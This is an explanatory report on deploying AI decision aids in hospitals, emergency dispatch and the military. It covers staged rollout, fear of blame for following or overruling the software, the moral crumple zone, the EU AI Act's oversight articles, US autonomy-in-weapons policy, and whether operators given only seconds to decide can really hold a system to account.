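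Finally, a tool needs a sponsor, someone with the authority and money to solve problems that users cannot solve themselves. One Brisbane consultant knew of no way to report faults, and a radiographer said that most colleagues had not heard that the software was coming. In Norway, patients waited less and made fewer visits to the emergency department, but radiologists, who did much of the work, saw little reduction in their workload in the short term. A head of radiology with a tight budget might reasonably decline to pay for such a tool. The sponsor therefore has to be senior enough to take account of the benefits to other departments.

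The counter-drone memorandum tries to deal with this by giving each approval hurdle a named owner, a deadline and a route for appeal. Under the memorandum, buying or delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised version in November, so it is too early to know whether the approach works.

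### Introducing a tool in stages

Organisations can find many of these problems before they affect decisions if they introduce a tool in stages. In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the tool processes live cases but the people making decisions do not see its output. In *limited use*, a few teams see the advice, preferably for decisions where a mistake does less harm. In *routine use*, all teams see it.

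| Stage | What to measure | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing data, delay, sensitivity and specificity on local cases, alerts per shift, errors that staff make without help | The advice arrives too late, or catches little that staff miss |
| Limited use | Whether decisions change for the better, time per decision, right advice rejected, wrong advice followed | People with the tool do no better than people without it |
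| Routine use | Changes in accuracy and in alert numbers, reasons for overruling the tool, unaided skill | The software, the equipment or the mix of cases changes |

Silent running gives the cleanest measure of a tool's accuracy, because the tool cannot yet influence what happens. Once staff act on an alert, a patient who would have deteriorated may recover, and the alert then looks false, so a better response from staff can make the tool seem less accurate. Silent running also shows how often staff would have noticed the problem anyway. It would have shown hospitals that Epic's first sepsis model rarely found a case that staff were not already treating.

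This stage is slow when the emergency is rare. In the Copenhagen trial, 0.7% of the calls the software processed concerned a cardiac arrest. At that rate, a call centre would need about 14,300 calls to observe 100 arrests. If the software detected 85 of them, its true sensitivity could still be about seven percentage points above or below 85%. Testing the software on recorded calls can be faster, but it does not show whether the live connection works.

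Silent running cannot show how people will respond to the advice. To learn that, the organisation needs to test people and the tool together, with deliberately chosen failures, and then allow limited use on real cases. Where ethical, it can show the advice in a random half of cases, as the Danish and Swedish dispatch trials did.

The Norwegian trust came close to following this sequence. It first checked the fracture software on 1,600 images at one hospital, then on about 300 at its other hospitals, and introduced it in all five of its units between August and December 2023. Severinsen and colleagues found that clinicians' trust in the software depended on this local testing. The organisation also held workshops at each hospital to discuss how the work would change. It mainly fell short by involving the radiographers late, although their work changed a great deal.

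The smaller tests were much less precise. Assuming that a fifth of the images showed a fracture and that the software found 90% of these fractures, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for the test on 1,600 images and nearly eight for the test on 300. The 300-image test could reveal a badly configured scanner but not a moderate loss of accuracy.

Naicker and colleagues recommend silent running partly because it lets an organisation correct faults before they harm staff's first impressions. Neither hospital study compared a staged introduction with an immediate one, so the case for stages rests on experience and common sense. Stages also postpone the benefits of a tool that works. A service already in a crisis may have to shorten the first stage, but it should then at least limit the decisions that the tool can influence.

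### Blame for ignoring advice and for following it

In studies of trauma care, some clinicians feared legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation that turned out to be right. The Brisbane radiologists had a similar worry. One registrar said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it", and a consultant thought radiologists had to review anything that appeared on the screen. Others worried about following the AI, and asked whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable if it made a mistake.

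Fear of blame can make an operator choose the worse option for the patient. Suppose a physician and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no decision. Let *r* be the chance that the physician is right, *B*ₒ the blame for wrongly overruling the tool and *B*𝒻 the blame for wrongly following it. A physician who wanted only to minimise expected blame would overrule the tool when

*r* > *B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*𝒻).

If wrongly following the tool and wrongly overruling it bring equal blame, the physician backs whichever answer is more likely to be right. If wrongly overruling it brings twice as much blame, she overrules it only when she is more than 67% likely to be right. If she is 60% likely to be right, she follows the tool even though she believes it is probably wrong. If people blame her more for wrongly following the tool, she may overrule it even when she believes it is probably right.

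Two experiments with members of the public suggest whether jurors would blame a physician more for accepting AI advice or for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice in favour of standard treatment gave physicians no similar protection.

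In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had detected the abnormality than when it had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce this effect.

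Both results suggest that overruling an AI can be legally risky when the AI turns out to have been right. They do not show how a real trial would end, because participants read short case descriptions on their own, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. Participants also knew that the patient had come to harm, which can make a warning look more obvious than it was.

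Records can make judgements in hindsight less fair if the software keeps every alert but not the circumstances. An investigator needs to know how many alerts the operator had that shift, how many were false, what the screen showed and how long the operator had to decide. Organisations could also reduce the fear of blame by stating in writing, in advance, when they will defend staff for following the AI's advice or for overruling it.

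### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that people who supervise complex automated systems can end up in a "moral crumple zone". A passage from her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, describes a person who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing to absorb the impact of a crash, but in Elish's analogy the person absorbs the damage, protecting the system's reputation.

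This can happen without anyone intending it. Investigators can easily name the operator because the operator acted last, while the decisions that left the operator without time or information may have been made years earlier and involved dozens of people. An officer is in this position if his organisation gives him 20 seconds to approve a target from a list he cannot check.

Blame can extend beyond the operator. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the controller's colleagues at the air navigation company, including managers, over the deaths in the Überlingen collision.

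The idea also does not excuse every operator. A physician who has five minutes and skips a ten-second look at the patient has made an avoidable mistake, whatever the software advised. The term applies when operators get more blame than their degree of control justifies, so an investigator has to establish how much control the operator had.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software for classifying emergency calls, prioritising the dispatch of ambulances, fire crews and police, and triaging emergency patients. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

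Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls "automation bias";
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
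- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use the system also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatch centre that gave even a well-designed tool to untrained staff would therefore not meet its duties.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

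The law calls for overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and doing so may not achieve much. In the spacecraft simulation, most students who were only given a warning still overlooked the aid's first failure. A warning label is one of the weakest methods a developer could rely on. There is better evidence for practice with failures, or for a display that makes checking quicker.

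Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision. A developer could provide an override button but leave users too little time, say, five seconds, to judge whether to press it. However, the article requires oversight to be effective and to suit the risks and context, so a regulator could argue that such a button is not enough. Courts will have to decide how much time effective oversight needs.

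The right to disregard the output "in any particular situation" could also conflict with rules that require staff to follow certain advice. A rule that a dispatcher must send an ambulance after every alert would be easier to defend if it let her cancel the ambulance when she has information the software lacks.

### US military policy on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders can exercise that judgement earlier, for example when deciding where and when to switch a system to automatic.

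The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons. To allow for decisions that leave almost no time, it exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles. The directive applies only to weapons, so software that recommends targets or drafts a battle plan for a person to carry out can influence who dies without falling under it. The law of war still applies to the decision.

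Policy is moving towards a smaller role for the operator. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg News, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions, but in future systems the AI will initiate them and a human will monitor. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. But it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them.

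A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing present systems and that part of the doctrine concerns future ones, but they suggest different approaches to human control.

The directive is also due to change. According to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced. People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*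 (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

Britain has put more emphasis on who is responsible for what. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes ethical principles from 2022, backed by defined roles and responsibilities, and more detailed policy directives from 2024. Defined roles make it easier to find the person who approved a tool, but they do not give the operator more time.

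### Whether a human with seconds makes anyone accountable

Keeping a person in the decision has advantages. Unlike software, a person can meaningfully explain a decision to an inquiry and be punished for it. Someone who expects to answer for a mistake also has a reason to demand a better tool or refuse a bad one. Even with only seconds to decide, an operator may have decisive information that the software lacks, such as a radio call from a friendly pilot.

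People may also be reluctant to follow AI advice that could kill bystanders. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study of military AI advice that found strong aversion to it, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high, rather than the automation bias that many fear. This is evidence against the view that people always approve AI recommendations. It does not show that they reject the right ones, since people reluctant to use AI may refuse good advice as readily as bad.

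Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human reviewer in US public administration can be present without being able to judge a tool's output. In Spatola's research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with more reliance over time, and people then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Rules that require only a human reviewer would not prevent this. Spatola wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure to a tool, and whether they can use their right to overrule it in practice.

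The problem may be worse in war, because an enemy can interfere with the data. *Human in the loop*, from the British AI security laboratory LASR, warns that human oversight cannot always keep pace with manipulated or degraded data. An operator who sees only falsified data has nothing to check it against.

A person can sign off on every decision and still have no realistic way of preventing most of the mistakes. In an invented example, an officer has five seconds to approve or reject each of 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If she catches a tenth of the errors, she stops two and signs off on 18. If she also rejects 1% of the correct recommendations, she loses about ten good ones. Punishing her would not make the next 1,000 decisions any safer, because she would still have only five seconds for each.

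The Straits Times article, a reprinted Financial Times column, argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it. This seems right when managers neglect to test the tool, or to limit how many decisions each operator gets, because they believe the operator is checking.

Whether a human in the loop secures accountability depends on what that person can do in the time available. An organisation can measure this by giving trained operators realistic cases with planted errors, under the real time limit and workload, and counting how many errors they catch. If 36 out of 40 officers catch an error, it is fair to ask why the officer on duty missed a similar error in a real case. If only two catch it, that officer behaved like nearly all of his or her colleagues, and the inquiry should examine the decision to rely on a five-second approval as a safeguard, and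 who made it.
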